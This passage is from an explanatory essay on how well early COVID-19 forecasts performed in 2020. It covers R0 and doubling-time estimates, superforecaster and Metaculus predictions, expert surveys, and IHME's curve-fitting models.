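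Researchers can rarely observe generation times, so they usually substitute the serial interval, the time between the first symptoms of one patient and those of the person they infect. Li and colleagues had only six pairs of patients, with intervals of 5, 9, 3, 7, 7 and 7 days, an average of 6.3. They combined these with a prior, an assumption made before looking at the data. Their prior was the serial interval of SARS, which averaged 8.4 days, and it raised their estimate to 7.5 days. Wu and colleagues used the SARS average of 8.4 days directly.

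Li and colleagues put R0 at 2.2, using a doubling time of 7.4 days. Zhao's refit used the same serial interval and gave an R0 of 3.7. Estimates for SARS ranged from about 2 to 4, so the original figure made the new virus look no more contagious than SARS, which health workers had contained.

But at a given growth rate, a longer serial interval raises R0, so the borrowed interval didn't make R0 too low. *Serial Interval of COVID-19 among Publicly Reported Confirmed Cases* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) later reported a mean of only 3.96 days in China. If the interval was that short and cases doubled every 3.7 days, the simple formula gives an R0 of 2.1. In that case, Li and colleagues had nearly the right R0 because two errors cancelled out, but their doubling time was still twice the correct value.

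The true R0 in Wuhan remains uncertain because estimates of it depend on the serial interval, which varies with how quickly patients are isolated. Sanche and colleagues cite data from Shenzhen that suggest a serial interval of about eight days when patients are isolated five days after their first symptoms, as they probably were early in the Wuhan outbreak. They used intervals of six to nine days and estimated an R0 of 5.7.

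R0 is therefore a poor guide to speed on its own. In *Transmissibility of 2019-nCoV* (Imai, Cori and colleagues, 2020), the Imperial team simulated epidemics that began with 40 infections from animals and found the R0 at which half of them reached 4,000 cases by 18 January. Their main estimate was 2.6, using the SARS generation time of 8.4 days, which implies that cases doubled about every five and a half days. The estimate fell to 2.1 with a generation time of 6.8 days and rose to 3.1 with 10.7 days. Read and colleagues had an R0 of 3.1, only slightly higher than Imperial's main estimate. But people in their model became infectious after four days and stopped infecting others 1.6 days later, on average, so cases doubled about every 2.4 days.

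Zhao's main criticism of the published R0 intervals is that they ignored uncertainty about the generation time. Later data from Singapore were compatible with a mean of four days and a standard deviation of two, but also with a mean of six and a standard deviation of four. If cases double every 2.5 days, R0 is 2.7 with the shorter times and about 3.5 with the longer ones. (Zhao gives 4.9 for the longer ones, but that doesn't follow from the formula.)

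In *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020) agree that most early intervals were too narrow, but they attribute this more to understated uncertainty about the growth rate. They compared seven estimates posted online between 23 and 26 January 2020. In late January, uncertainty about the average generation time added very little beyond the uncertainty about growth, although the variation in generation times between cases did matter. Pooling the seven studies gave an R0 of 3.0, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.6, and only one of the seven had a wider interval.

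### How much of this is hindsight

Zhao wrote the reanalysis in December 2020, knowing what had happened, and calls it an opinion piece. The reanalysis also vindicates Zhao's early work. Researchers who publish within weeks of discovering a virus will make mistakes, but waiting for better data would have left governments without estimates. A Johns Hopkins review, *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia*, notes that Li and colleagues found slower growth than later studies but still considers their data valuable for controlling the epidemic.

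However, anyone with the daily counts from the paper by Li and colleagues could have done the simple refit on 29 January. The travel ban was front-page news, so its effect on exported cases was also foreseeable, though few people seem to have thought of it.

There were also signs of faster growth before either journal paper appeared. Park and colleagues later pooled the seven January studies and got a growth rate that implies a doubling time of about 4.1 days, with an interval from 2.8 to 5.8. But one of the studies that found the fastest growth depended heavily on its assumptions, and its R0 fell from 5.5 to 3.3 if the share of cases reported had doubled between 17 and 20 January. A reader in early February could not have known which estimate was right, but had good reason to doubt that 7.4 days was precise.

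### Thirty days of growth

The table shows how much infections would multiply in 30 days at each of the estimated rates if nothing slowed them down.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7.4 days | 17-fold |
| Wu and colleagues | 6.4 days | 26-fold |
| Park and colleagues, pooled | 4.1 days | 160-fold |
| Zhao, refit of the data from Li and colleagues | 3.7 days | 280-fold |
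| Zhao, corrected for the travel ban | 2.7 days | 2,200-fold |
| Sanche and colleagues, first arrivals | 2.4 days | 5,800-fold |

These projections assume unchecked spread, which no country allowed for long once it had noticed the virus. But they show how much time a government had to notice it. Ten infections become 10,000 in about 74 days at the slowest rate for Wuhan in the table, and in about 27 days if they double every 2.7 days.

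Li and colleagues published an interval of 4.2 to 14 days for the doubling time, which is consistent with between 4-fold and 140-fold growth in a month. But according to Zhao, almost all media reports gave only the central estimates.

Using an average doubling time underestimates expected growth. Suppose a forecaster thinks doubling times of 7.4 days and 2.7 days are equally likely. A doubling time halfway between them gives 60-fold growth in 30 days. But the two original doubling times give 17-fold and 2,200-fold growth, an average of about 1,100-fold, because the faster possibility contributes almost all of the expected infections.

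## What forecasters and experts predicted from January to April 2020

The 200,000-case question tested whether good forecasters would allow for such fast growth. When it opened on 28 January 2020, WHO had reported 2,798 cases. On the public site, Good Judgment Open, 831 people answered it, more than four times the site's average. A panel of superforecasters answered the same question separately. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, they had been among the most accurate 1% to 2% of forecasters in government-funded tournaments from 2011 to 2015, or had since come near the top on the public site.

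In early February the panel expected between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, according to Law's *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (2020). China had reported about 24,000 by then, so the panel was sensibly predicting at least a fourfold rise in six weeks. On 20 February it put the chance of more than 200,000 cases at 3%. Its confidence in the 100,000 to 200,000 range peaked at 96% in early March, according to Eurasia Group. On 13 March, a week before the deadline, it still gave that range an 86% chance and anything higher 13%.

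China's total was almost flat by March, so whether the world would reach 200,000 cases by 20 March depended on the other countries. The table shows how fast their cases had to double for the world to reach that total in time, and how fast they had been doubling since the date in the row above.

| WHO report | Cases outside China | Doubling time needed | Recent doubling time | Panel's chance of more than 200,000 |
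|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 1,073 | 4.3 days | Unclear | 3% |
| 4 March | 12,668 | 4.9 days | 3.7 days | At most 4% |
| 12 March | 44,279 | 5.6 days | 4.4 days | 13% (on 13 March) |

On 20 February the forecasters had little evidence. By 4 March WHO listed 12,668 cases outside China, almost twelve times as many as 13 days earlier. At that pace the world total would have reached about 345,000 by 20 March, and even if growth had slowed by a quarter, it would still have reached 200,000. Leaving out the cruise ship passengers who complicated the February figures makes the growth look even faster, so the ship does not excuse the forecasters. New restrictions would barely have affected the counts by the deadline.

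The early March forecast was therefore a worse mistake than the 3% of 20 February, although the earlier one is much better known.

### Two outbreaks in one total

Eurasia Group's note of 13 March shows how a forecaster could still predict a total below 200,000. The latest total was 125,288, up about 7,000 in a day, after an increase of 5,000 the day before. Adding 7,000 a day for eight days gives 181,000, so the note's projection of 190,000 must have allowed for slightly larger increases. If the daily increase had kept growing by 2,000 each day, as it just had, the total would have reached 253,000.

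The world total also combined an outbreak that had nearly stopped with one that was growing exponentially. After a small correction to Norway's figures, WHO listed 80,981 cases in China on 12 March, only 26 more than the day before, and 44,279 elsewhere. Five days earlier, WHO had listed 21,110 outside China, so those cases had doubled in just under five days. If they went on doubling every five days and China stayed flat, the total on 20 March would be

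80,981 + 44,279 × 2^(8/5) ≈ 215,000

The actual total was 234,073 cases. WHO listed 81,300 of them in China, which left 152,773 elsewhere, so the calculation was about 8% too low. Anyone could have done this calculation on 12 March using two WHO reports.

The doubling time might have changed, for example if countries had run out of tests. But even someone who considered every doubling time from four to seven days equally likely should have given 200,000 cases a 54% chance. The panel's 13% gets a Brier score of 0.76, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

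Splitting the total further, by country, would also have helped. South Korea had 7,869 cases on 12 March but had added only 114 in a day, while Italy had added 2,313 to reach 12,462. The slowdown in South Korea partly hid how fast the virus was spreading in Europe.

### A near miss or overconfidence?

Law's article in Time treated the panel's forecast as a success, and its headline called the superforecasters' predictions "eerily accurate". The world had reached 200,000 cases only one day before the date in the question. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication saw the same question as a warning about overconfidence.

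Law has a point about the forecast from early February. The count grew roughly tenfold and ended only 17% above the top of the panel's range. But a forecaster who gives an outcome a 3% chance is claiming more than that the total will probably be a little lower. In its later forecasts, the panel gave the actual result almost no chance.

Whether a forecast for a single day proves right also depends partly on luck. If cases outside China had kept doubling every four and a half days, the answer to a question about 27 March would have been above 500,000. On 18 March, WHO moved the daily cut-off for its reports from 10 a.m. back to midnight, so the final count left out ten hours of new cases, or about 10,000 at the last day's rate.

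The public crowd on Good Judgment Open finished at 100% on the correct range, but this is not evidence of foresight because the question closed early, on 20 March, after WHO had announced that the total was above 200,000.

Superforecasters could also be too pessimistic. In late May, Fauci said there was a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year, and he was right. According to Law's article, Steve Roth, a superforecaster and semi-retired market researcher, thought this was unrealistic and expected a vaccine in mid-2021.

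### Deaths and infections on Metaculus

On 27 January 2020, Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, asked how many people would die of COVID-19 before 2021. The final median forecast was 2.04 million, with a 50% probability that the number would be between 1.52 and 2.91 million (Metaculus, *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel*, 2020). Metaculus settled the question at 5.08 million, so the median was 60% too low.

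Countries had reported far fewer deaths than that. Metaculus' *How many deaths related to COVID-19 will be reported* (2020) asked for the number WHO would report, "as opposed to estimated", and the answer was 1,799,144. That wording suggests that the first question used an estimate of all deaths, including unrecorded ones, which would also explain why Metaculus settled it only in May 2022. The median of 2.04 million was 13% higher than the reported count.

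The estimated death toll also depends on the question. Metaculus' *If the total estimated number of novel coronavirus cases before 2021 exceeds* asked how many people would die in the same period if infections passed 100 million, and Metaculus settled it at 5.67 million. Its forecasters had put half of their probability between 1.13 and 7.67 million, a range that includes both estimates.

These results are weak evidence of what people believed in spring 2020, because the main question stayed open until 1 November, by which time forecasters knew how most of the year had gone.

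Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020) is more useful here because it closed on 28 March. The median forecast was 331 million infections by the end of the year, about 4% of the world's population. This was less than a third of the actual number, but the forecasters had given a 29% chance to the correct answer, more than one billion, which was the highest the question allowed.

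### What the American surveys found

For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed specialists in infectious disease modelling every week from 18 February to 12 May 2020. They invited 72 specialists, of whom 41 took part, with 15 to 22 answering in any week. For most of the early questions, the specialists gave the smallest, most likely and largest possible value of a figure, such as the number of reported American cases at the end of the week. McAndrew and Reich turned each specialist's answers into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions into one, called a linear pool.

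In the first four surveys, the pool's median forecast of cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5%, though errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. On 9 March, experts began to receive feedback on their earlier answers, and their forecasts then improved. But the task also got easier. WHO's count of American cases rose from 987 to 10,442 between 12 and 20 March, partly because the country was testing more people, but by late April the count was growing far more slowly.

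The experts also underestimated how many infections the tests had missed. Across seven surveys, their pooled median estimate of the share of infections confirmed by laboratories ranged from 6% to 16%. For early March, their pooled estimates of total infections were 100 to 1,000 times lower than those from several models fitted a year later. Models run at the time also produced estimates that were too low. If so many people already had the virus, reported cases could rise very quickly once more of them were tested.

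The experts did much better on deaths. On 16 March, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100, the pool gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project, which collected figures from the states, counted 336,802. The pool's medians in five surveys ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, all too low, but the actual number was within the pool's range every time.

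This result is strange because next week is usually easier to predict than next winter, but the number of cases reported the next week depended on how fast testing would expand, which was hard to guess in March. For deaths over the whole year, an expert could start from the share of people likely to catch the virus and the share of those infected who were likely to die. The range for deaths could also be very wide, and on 16 March its lower limit was 6,000.

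Some later questions asked for two projections, one if a state lifted restrictions and one if it didn't. On 4 May the pool expected Texas to have 1,358 new cases a day in mid-June if the state kept reopening and 825 if it stopped. Texas reopened its shops, and the projection for continued reopening was 23% off. For Georgia the pool expected 1,044 cases a day if restrictions were loosened and 487 if restrictions stayed in place. McAndrew and Reich used the lower projection, which had an error of 18%, because the state had extended its stay-at-home order for vulnerable people. But Georgia had already begun to reopen, and the projection for looser restrictions was 75% too high.

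### The survey that went wrong

The survey of 16 and 17 March became the best known because the news site FiveThirtyEight published its results. The 18 experts surveyed predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by 22 and by 29 March. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared their predictions with the outcomes.

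| Date | Pool's 80% range | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 7,061 to 24,180 | 33,404 |
| 29 March | 10,500 to 81,500 | 139,061 |

The count for 29 March exceeded the highest figure that 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible. On 21 March, Axios' *Even the best coronavirus scenario is terrible* (2020) still presented the range of 10,500 to 81,500 as an example of serious expert opinion. WHO had listed 10,442 American cases on 20 March, so the country had almost reached the bottom of the range nine days before the forecast date.

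McAndrew and Reich nevertheless report that all thirteen of the pool's 90% ranges for cases at the end of the week contained the outcome. Both results can be right, because a 90% range can include a number that the narrower 80% range misses, as it did for 22 March. The thirteen don't include the much larger miss for 29 March, because that forecast was made nearly two weeks ahead.

### What British experts and the public expected

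In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other people in Britain for four predictions about the rest of the year. The researchers found the experts through social media, and most were statisticians, modellers, clinicians or epidemiologists. All participants gave a best estimate and then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| Question, to the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held | Public whose range held |
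|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The experts underestimated deaths and infections in Britain but overestimated the worldwide fatality rate. Members of the public expected the virus to kill a much larger share of the people it infected than the experts did, but they expected fewer deaths because they thought so few people would catch it. Many may have confused infections with reported cases.

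The public's answers were inconsistent with each other, since 250,000 infections at 40 deaths per 1,000 would mean 10,000 deaths, half their median prediction. People who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did somewhat better, but their ranges still contained the actual number only 10% to 27% of the time. Recchia and colleagues describe a similar result from a German survey in March, where actual deaths passed the median prediction for the whole year after only 16 days.

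The survey may exaggerate how overconfident people were. Participants gave their best estimate before their range, and people who do this tend to choose a range close to that estimate. They also had little incentive to answer carefully. Of the four outcomes, only the number of deaths was a direct count. Recchia and colleagues calculated the other three from an estimate of the fatality rate that Imperial College published in October 2020.

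Still, the result fits earlier research. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies, most of them of experienced professionals judging problems in their own field. In every study, fewer than 90% of the correct answers fell inside the participants' 90% ranges. But Recchia and colleagues also cite a study that found intelligence analysts tended to be underconfident, perhaps because they are accountable to others for their forecasts.

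### Why the pool did better than its members

An expert's range reflects that person's own doubts, while a pool also reflects how much the experts disagree. If all experts have equal weight, then

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of their mean estimates

Suppose one expert expects 5,000 to 10,000 cases next week, another 10,000 to 20,000 and a third 20,000 to 40,000, and each considers every number in their range equally likely. If the outcome is 30,000, it falls outside two of the three ranges. Pooling the forecasts with equal weight gives a 90% range of 5,750 to 37,000, which contains the outcome but is wider than any of the experts' own ranges.

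With 18 experts, each contributes 5.6% of the pool's probability. An outcome is too high for the pool's 90% range only if the pool's probability of anything higher is below 5%, so a single expert who is almost certain of a higher number can keep the outcome inside the range. The 80% range leaves out 10% at each end, so it would take two such experts.

For 29 March, three experts gave a largest possible value above the actual count, but the pooled forecast still missed because McAndrew and Reich's method assigns very little probability to numbers near an expert's largest value. If an expert answered 10,000, 20,000 and 150,000, for example, the method would assign less than a 1% chance to anything above 139,061.

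Pooling forecasts can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. In March almost all the experts underestimated how fast reported cases would rise, so the pooled forecast was too low as well. Pooling can also make ranges too wide if the individual experts are already well calibrated. McAndrew and Reich think the pooled 90% ranges may have been too wide, because all 13 contained the true value. But 13 independent, perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would all contain the true value about a quarter of the time, so this record doesn't show that the pooled ranges were too wide.

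The experts' pooled forecast was also more reliable than their individual forecasts. It ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, although it was rarely the best. Giving more weight to experts with good past scores hardly improved it, because the same people didn't keep doing well.

Shared mistakes also make it easy to misread a single survey. Only three of the 18 experts' 80% ranges contained the outcome for 29 March. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert* at first argued that about 14 should have done so if the experts were well calibrated. A reader pointed out the error with the example of a hundred-sided die. If everyone gives 11 to 90 as their 80% range for a roll, they are all perfectly calibrated, but on any one roll they are all right or all wrong.

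The 15 experts whose forecasts were too low don't count as 15 separate failures, because they were all predicting the same outcome. The same goes for the British survey, which asked thousands of people only four closely related questions. The very narrow ranges that some experts gave are better evidence of overconfidence, because the outcome was so far outside them.

### Did amateurs see it first?

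Some people without training in epidemiology later claimed to have recognised the danger before the experts did. Members of LessWrong, an online forum about better reasoning, were especially proud of their record. But the forum's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February 2020. On 25 February, the CDC had told Americans to prepare for severe disruption, and San Francisco had declared an emergency. On 26 February, Canada's health minister had advised people to stockpile food and medicine.

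In a late January poll, 37% of Americans said they were very concerned that the virus would spread in the United States. Lucey had been warning of a possible disaster since early January.

Slate Star Codex lists several well-known people who were right about the virus, including Bill Gates, the economist Robin Hanson and Christakis, and says that only one of them is an expert in the field. This is a little unfair to Christakis, who is a physician. More importantly, admirers compiled the list afterwards. Thousands of people had opinions on the virus, so some were bound to be alarmed early. To judge their foresight, we would also need to know how often they had raised false alarms.

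Bloggers may still have influenced British policy. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, later credited writers from this community with persuading him that the policy had to change. Some experts were giving similar warnings, so his account doesn't show that the bloggers knew more than the experts, but he may have been more willing to listen to the bloggers.

There is better evidence that amateurs can match experts at making numerical predictions about an epidemic that has already begun. In early May 2020, McAndrew and Reich's experts and Metaculus users both predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year, and Recchia and colleagues report the results.

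| Group | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 256,000 | 118,000 to 1.2 million |
| Metaculus | 197,000 | 120,000 to 460,000 |

Both ranges contain the COVID Tracking Project's count of 336,802. The experts' median was closer to that count, but the Metaculus range was less than a third as wide. A weighted interval score calculated from the median and the two ends of the range is about 99,000 for the experts and 69,000 for Metaculus, where lower is better. One question isn't enough to show which group was better, but Recchia and colleagues note that Metaculus users seem to have beaten the modellers on several others.

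Tetlock told Law that experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but that talented amateurs seemed better at adjusting their probabilities as the crisis developed. A colleague at Good Judgment said superforecasters excel at predicting how people and governments will behave. But new restrictions hardly affect reported cases within a week, so if amateurs also forecast well a week ahead, other skills must matter too, such as judging how many infected people are still waiting for a test.

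Amateurs could be badly overconfident too. In April 2020 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, and two other amateurs made predictions on twenty questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, all three gave a 90% chance that lockdowns would end by November. They were wrong, though the other two amateurs thought the question was ambiguous because some places had eased their lockdowns and then tightened them again.

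In early April, the experts gave only a 27.5% chance that American hospital admissions would peak that month and about 70% to later months, according to Wiese (2020). The first wave peaked in April, but a larger one followed in winter, so the accuracy of this forecast also depends on whether the question meant the first wave's peak or the highest peak overall.

### Acting on a small probability

Alexander thought the main failure of early 2020 was that journalists and officials took "probably not" to mean "no". If experts thought there was a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic, he argued, that should have been the headline. He accepted that the pandemic was hard to predict in mid-February, and pointed out that the stock market had reached a record high on 12 February.

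Alexander compared this to a survey he once ran about cryonics, which involves freezing people's brains in the hope of reviving them later. Frequent users of a forum on reasoning, many of whom had paid for the procedure, gave it a 12% chance of working, while people with no interest in it gave it 15%. The two groups gave similar odds but disagreed about whether such a chance was worth the money. Alexander suspected that the people who took COVID-19 seriously early on were similar. They may have given a pandemic no higher probability than the experts did, but they acted on it.

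The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that the virus probably wouldn't become a "nightmare pandemic" but still could. She then urged people to buy food and supplies, which was good advice even though her forecast was wrong.

Whether a wrong forecast does harm depends on how much the precaution costs. By the same reasoning as for the 1976 flu vaccine, someone who thinks a pandemic has a 3% chance of happening should pay up to 3% of the damage a precaution would prevent, and someone who thinks the chance is 30% should pay up to 30%. Both should buy masks and tests if these cost 1% of the damage they would prevent, but only the second should close schools if that costs 10%. Alexander's argument therefore works best for cheap precautions.

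It is weaker for the "tough measures", such as quarantine and social distancing, that he thought a 10% or 20% chance would have justified. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance that reported cases would reach 200,000 by 20 March. This was one of the few numbers available, and a government that took it as the chance of a pandemic might reasonably have decided to wait, even though a virus could cause a pandemic without reaching that many reported cases by then.

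Alexander's claim about the experts is also hard to test, because most of those who reassured the public in February never gave a probability. They may have thought a pandemic almost impossible, or thought it fairly likely and failed to say so. Alexander wanted journalists to ask experts how confident they were, in percent, which would have shown which of these mistakes they were making. The probability was no longer small by 16 March, when McAndrew and Reich's experts gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 American deaths.

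## Fitting a curve to predict the peak and the end

By late March 2020, American hospitals needed to know when their worst week would come and how many beds they would need. A popular method was to fit a curve of a familiar shape to the deaths or cases so far and use the rest of the curve as the forecast.

One common choice is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S:

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

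C(t) is the total number of cases up to day t, r is the early growth rate, t₀ is the day new cases peak, and K is the final total. A computer adjusts r, t₀ and K until the curve fits the reported counts as closely as possible. The forecaster can then read off the peak and the total, and work out when new cases will fall below any chosen number.

On this curve, new cases per day form a single symmetrical hill. There are as many new cases ten days after the peak as ten days before it, and half of all cases come after the peak. So anyone who uses the curve has already assumed that the decline will mirror the rise and that there will be no second wave.

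The way a virus spreads doesn't guarantee either. The speed of the rise depends on the reproduction number before people change their behaviour, and the speed of the decline on the number afterwards. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 2.5, cases doubled every 3.8 days. If restrictions then lower the number to 0.9, cases halve only every 33 days, so the decline takes almost nine times as long as the rise.

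### IHME's bell curve

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published the best-known forecast of this kind on 26 March 2020. IHME had first developed the model for the university's hospitals.

*Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that most early forecasts came from compartmental models. These divide the population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered (SIR), and calculate how people move between them. SEIR models add a group of people who have caught the virus but can't yet pass it on. IHME objected that such models projected millions of deaths because they ignored how people and governments would respond. It worked from recorded deaths, which it trusted more than case counts because testing varied from place to place.

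IHME assumed that daily deaths in each state would follow a bell curve:

daily deaths = h × e^(−α²(t − β)²)

Here h is the number of deaths on the worst day, β is the date of that day, and α sets how narrow the bell is. A bell curve falls very fast at the end. Suppose deaths peak at 2,300 a day and halve in the next 18 days. On a bell curve, they fall to about 144 a day 36 days after the peak and to four or five a day after 54. If they kept halving every 18 days instead, there would still be about 290 a day after 54 days.

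In March most states had too few deaths to show where their curves would bend, and 23 had too few for IHME to fit a curve. IHME therefore used Wuhan, the only place where a large outbreak had almost ended, to estimate how restrictions affect the date of the peak and the final death toll. For each state it counted the days between the death rate reaching 0.31 per million and the start of restrictions such as school closures and stay-at-home orders. It assumed that states without enough restrictions would impose them within a week, and that three of the four kinds of restriction it counted would make a state's outbreak follow a path like Wuhan's.

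The model predicted 81,114 American deaths over the next four months, with a 95% range from 38,242 to 162,106. It also predicted that daily deaths would pass 2,300 in the second week of April and drop below ten between 31 May and 6 June. The peak came at about the predicted time, but the country was still recording hundreds of deaths a day in early June.

### Five weeks of revisions

IHME revised the forecast often. In early April the central figure fell from 93,531 to 60,415 within days, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. On 17 April IHME announced that daily deaths might have peaked two days earlier and forecast a total of 60,308 deaths by 4 August. That month President Trump also offered hope of a final toll below 60,000.

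| Date of forecast in 2020 | US deaths by about the start of August | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 |
| 29 April | 72,433 | |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |
| 10 May | 137,184 | 102,783 to 223,489 |

The United States passed 150,000 reported deaths at the end of July. That number was within IHME's March range but outside its April range, even though IHME had three more weeks of data in April. The extra data made a bell curve fit more tightly but did not make deaths any more likely to follow one.

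The April forecast failed quickly. At the end of the month GeekWire reported a forecast of 72,860 deaths by 4 August, when Johns Hopkins University had already counted 60,475. The forecast therefore allowed for about 12,400 more deaths in more than three months. The country was then recording about 1,900 a day, and at that rate the total would pass the forecast in a week.

IHME's second paper, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), used 13 places where deaths had peaked, instead of Wuhan alone. They included six Italian regions, four Spanish ones and two counties near Seattle. In some of them, such as Liguria, deaths had stayed near their peak much longer than in Madrid. For states with enough data, IHME therefore added together 13 bell curves placed two days apart, with different weights. The combined curve could have a flatter top, but after the last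 of the 13 curves peaked, predicted deaths still had to fall as fast as on a single curve.

In late April IHME said that many states had flatter peaks than expected and that deaths were "not falling very quickly after the peak", as quoted in the International Business Times. Reopening can't have been the main cause of the slow decline, because most people who died in late April had caught the virus weeks earlier, when most of the country was under stay-at-home orders.

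On 4 May IHME combined its curve with a compartmental model, and the forecast almost doubled. IHME (2020) attributed the increase to people moving about more and to the easing of restrictions expected in 31 states by 11 May. Its director, Christopher Murray, now expected the epidemic in many states to "extend through the summer". Unlike the old model, the new one could predict a resurgence, so the change of method also raised the forecast, but the announcement doesn't show how much of the increase came from the method and how much from the changes in movement and restrictions. Six days later, IHME's *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* (2020) raised the forecast again slightly. IHME used the combined model until 26 May, when it replaced the bell curve with a more flexible one, according to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

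### Testing the ranges

A forecast for August takes months to check, but IHME also published a predicted number of deaths, with a 95% range, for each state and day. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared these predictions with the deaths that Johns Hopkins recorded.

On each day from 30 March to 2 April, reported deaths in between 51% and 76% of states fell outside the range that IHME had published the day before, instead of the expected 5%. On 30 March, 47% of states reported fewer deaths than the bottom of their range, but the next day 51% reported more than the top. States often report deaths late and in batches, which probably explains some of this swing, since the epidemic itself can't have reversed in a day. But a range for reported deaths has to allow for reporting delays too.

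Coverage rose sharply in April, when the next-day ranges contained the actual death count in 74% to 100% of states. Marchant and colleagues found that this was largely because IHME had made the ranges much wider. Its central estimates were no more accurate. After the major revision in early May, the ranges narrowed again and next-day coverage fell to 45%. This time most of the misses were overestimates.

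In *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked predictions of daily deaths, made one to 14 days ahead, for New York State, where forecasts mattered most in March. Recorded deaths fell outside IHME's original 95% ranges 46% of the time. This dropped to 26% in April, when the ranges were 300 to 2,000 deaths wide, and rose to 47% after the May revision. Only about one in ten of all the predictions by the study's four models came within 10% of the recorded number, so IHME wasn't unusually bad.

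The recorded number was uncertain. Johns Hopkins and the New York Times reported different daily deaths for New York State, and a corrected Johns Hopkins series showed a negative number for 19 April. Marchant and colleagues, who used Johns Hopkins data and assessed forecasts only a few days ahead, had called IHME's predictions for the state consistently accurate.

IHME's forecasts of intensive-care beds are harder to excuse. Every forecast from 25 to 31 March greatly overestimated how many beds New York would need on 1 April, and the true number fell outside every range, even though the ranges were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April, the forecasts were too low. In late April, IHME predicted that New York would need no intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients by mid-May, but hospitals were still treating many of them then. A symmetrical curve can easily produce both errors,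 because a peak that is too tall and narrow puts too many patients near the top and too few in the weeks after.

Ioannidis and colleagues describe different errors in two other states. IHME's forecast of 31 March for New Jersey was accurate at first but then too low, while the one for California predicted a peak in intensive care that never came. The three critical studies aren't fully independent, because Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner worked on all of them.

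Chin and colleagues also link inflated forecasts of bed needs to a disastrous decision in New York, where hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes. But the state issued its directive on 25 March, a day before IHME announced its model, so other projections must have influenced the decision more.

### Exact end dates

IHME at least gave wide ranges for its totals. In April 2020, a laboratory at the Singapore University of Technology and Design published end dates for many countries on its website. It fitted a single-wave SIR model to each country's reported cases and calculated when 97%, 99% and 100% of the expected cases would have occurred. In late April it expected the United States to reach 97% around the middle of May. By then the country had reported about 1.4 million cases, about 7% of the roughly 20 million it reported in 2020 alone. The laboratory did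 warn readers that too much optimism about the dates could be dangerous.

On 5 May the White House Council of Economic Advisers posted a chart of daily American deaths on Twitter. One line, labelled "cubic fit", dropped almost to zero by mid-May, when more than 1,000 Americans a day were still dying of COVID-19. The council described the line as a way to visualise the data, but it continued past the last data point.

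A cubic is a curve of the form a + bt + ct² + dt³. Its four adjustable numbers let it fit almost any single rise and fall, but it isn't based on how diseases spread. Beyond the data, the t³ term soon outweighs the others, and the curve rises or falls faster and faster. A logistic curve at least levels off at a total, as a real outbreak eventually does.

### Two curves that agree until it is too late

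The main problem is that the early part of an epidemic contains very little information about its final size, and choosing a more sensible curve doesn't solve it. For example, two logistic curves can both start at ten cases and grow at nearly the same rate at first, 0.2025 a day for one and 0.2 for the other, but the first ends at 10,000 cases and the second at 100,000.

| Day | Smaller outbreak, total cases | Larger outbreak, total cases |
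|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 74 |
| 20 | 543 | 543 |
| 25 | 1,370 | 1,460 |
| 30 | 3,030 | 3,880 |
| 40 | 7,670 | 23,000 |
| 60 | 9,950 | 94,200 |
| End | 10,000 | 100,000 |

For the first 20 days the curves differ by at most about 2%. Real counts vary far more than that from day to day, so no method of fitting could tell the outbreaks apart. Even on day 25 the gap is only 7%, which a modest increase in testing could produce. The smaller outbreak peaks on day 34 and the larger on day 46, at ten times as many new cases a day.

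This happens because both curves are practically exponential while C is small compared with K, so K hardly affects them. K begins to matter only when growth slows visibly. By then the peak is close, and the forecast comes too late for much of the planning it was meant to inform.

Real epidemics are harder still, because growth can slow without stopping. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this with a compartmental model of Spain's lockdown. In the model, susceptible people go into confinement at a rate q and come out at a rate p. If the lockdown lasts, the reproduction number settles at

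R0 × p / (p + q)

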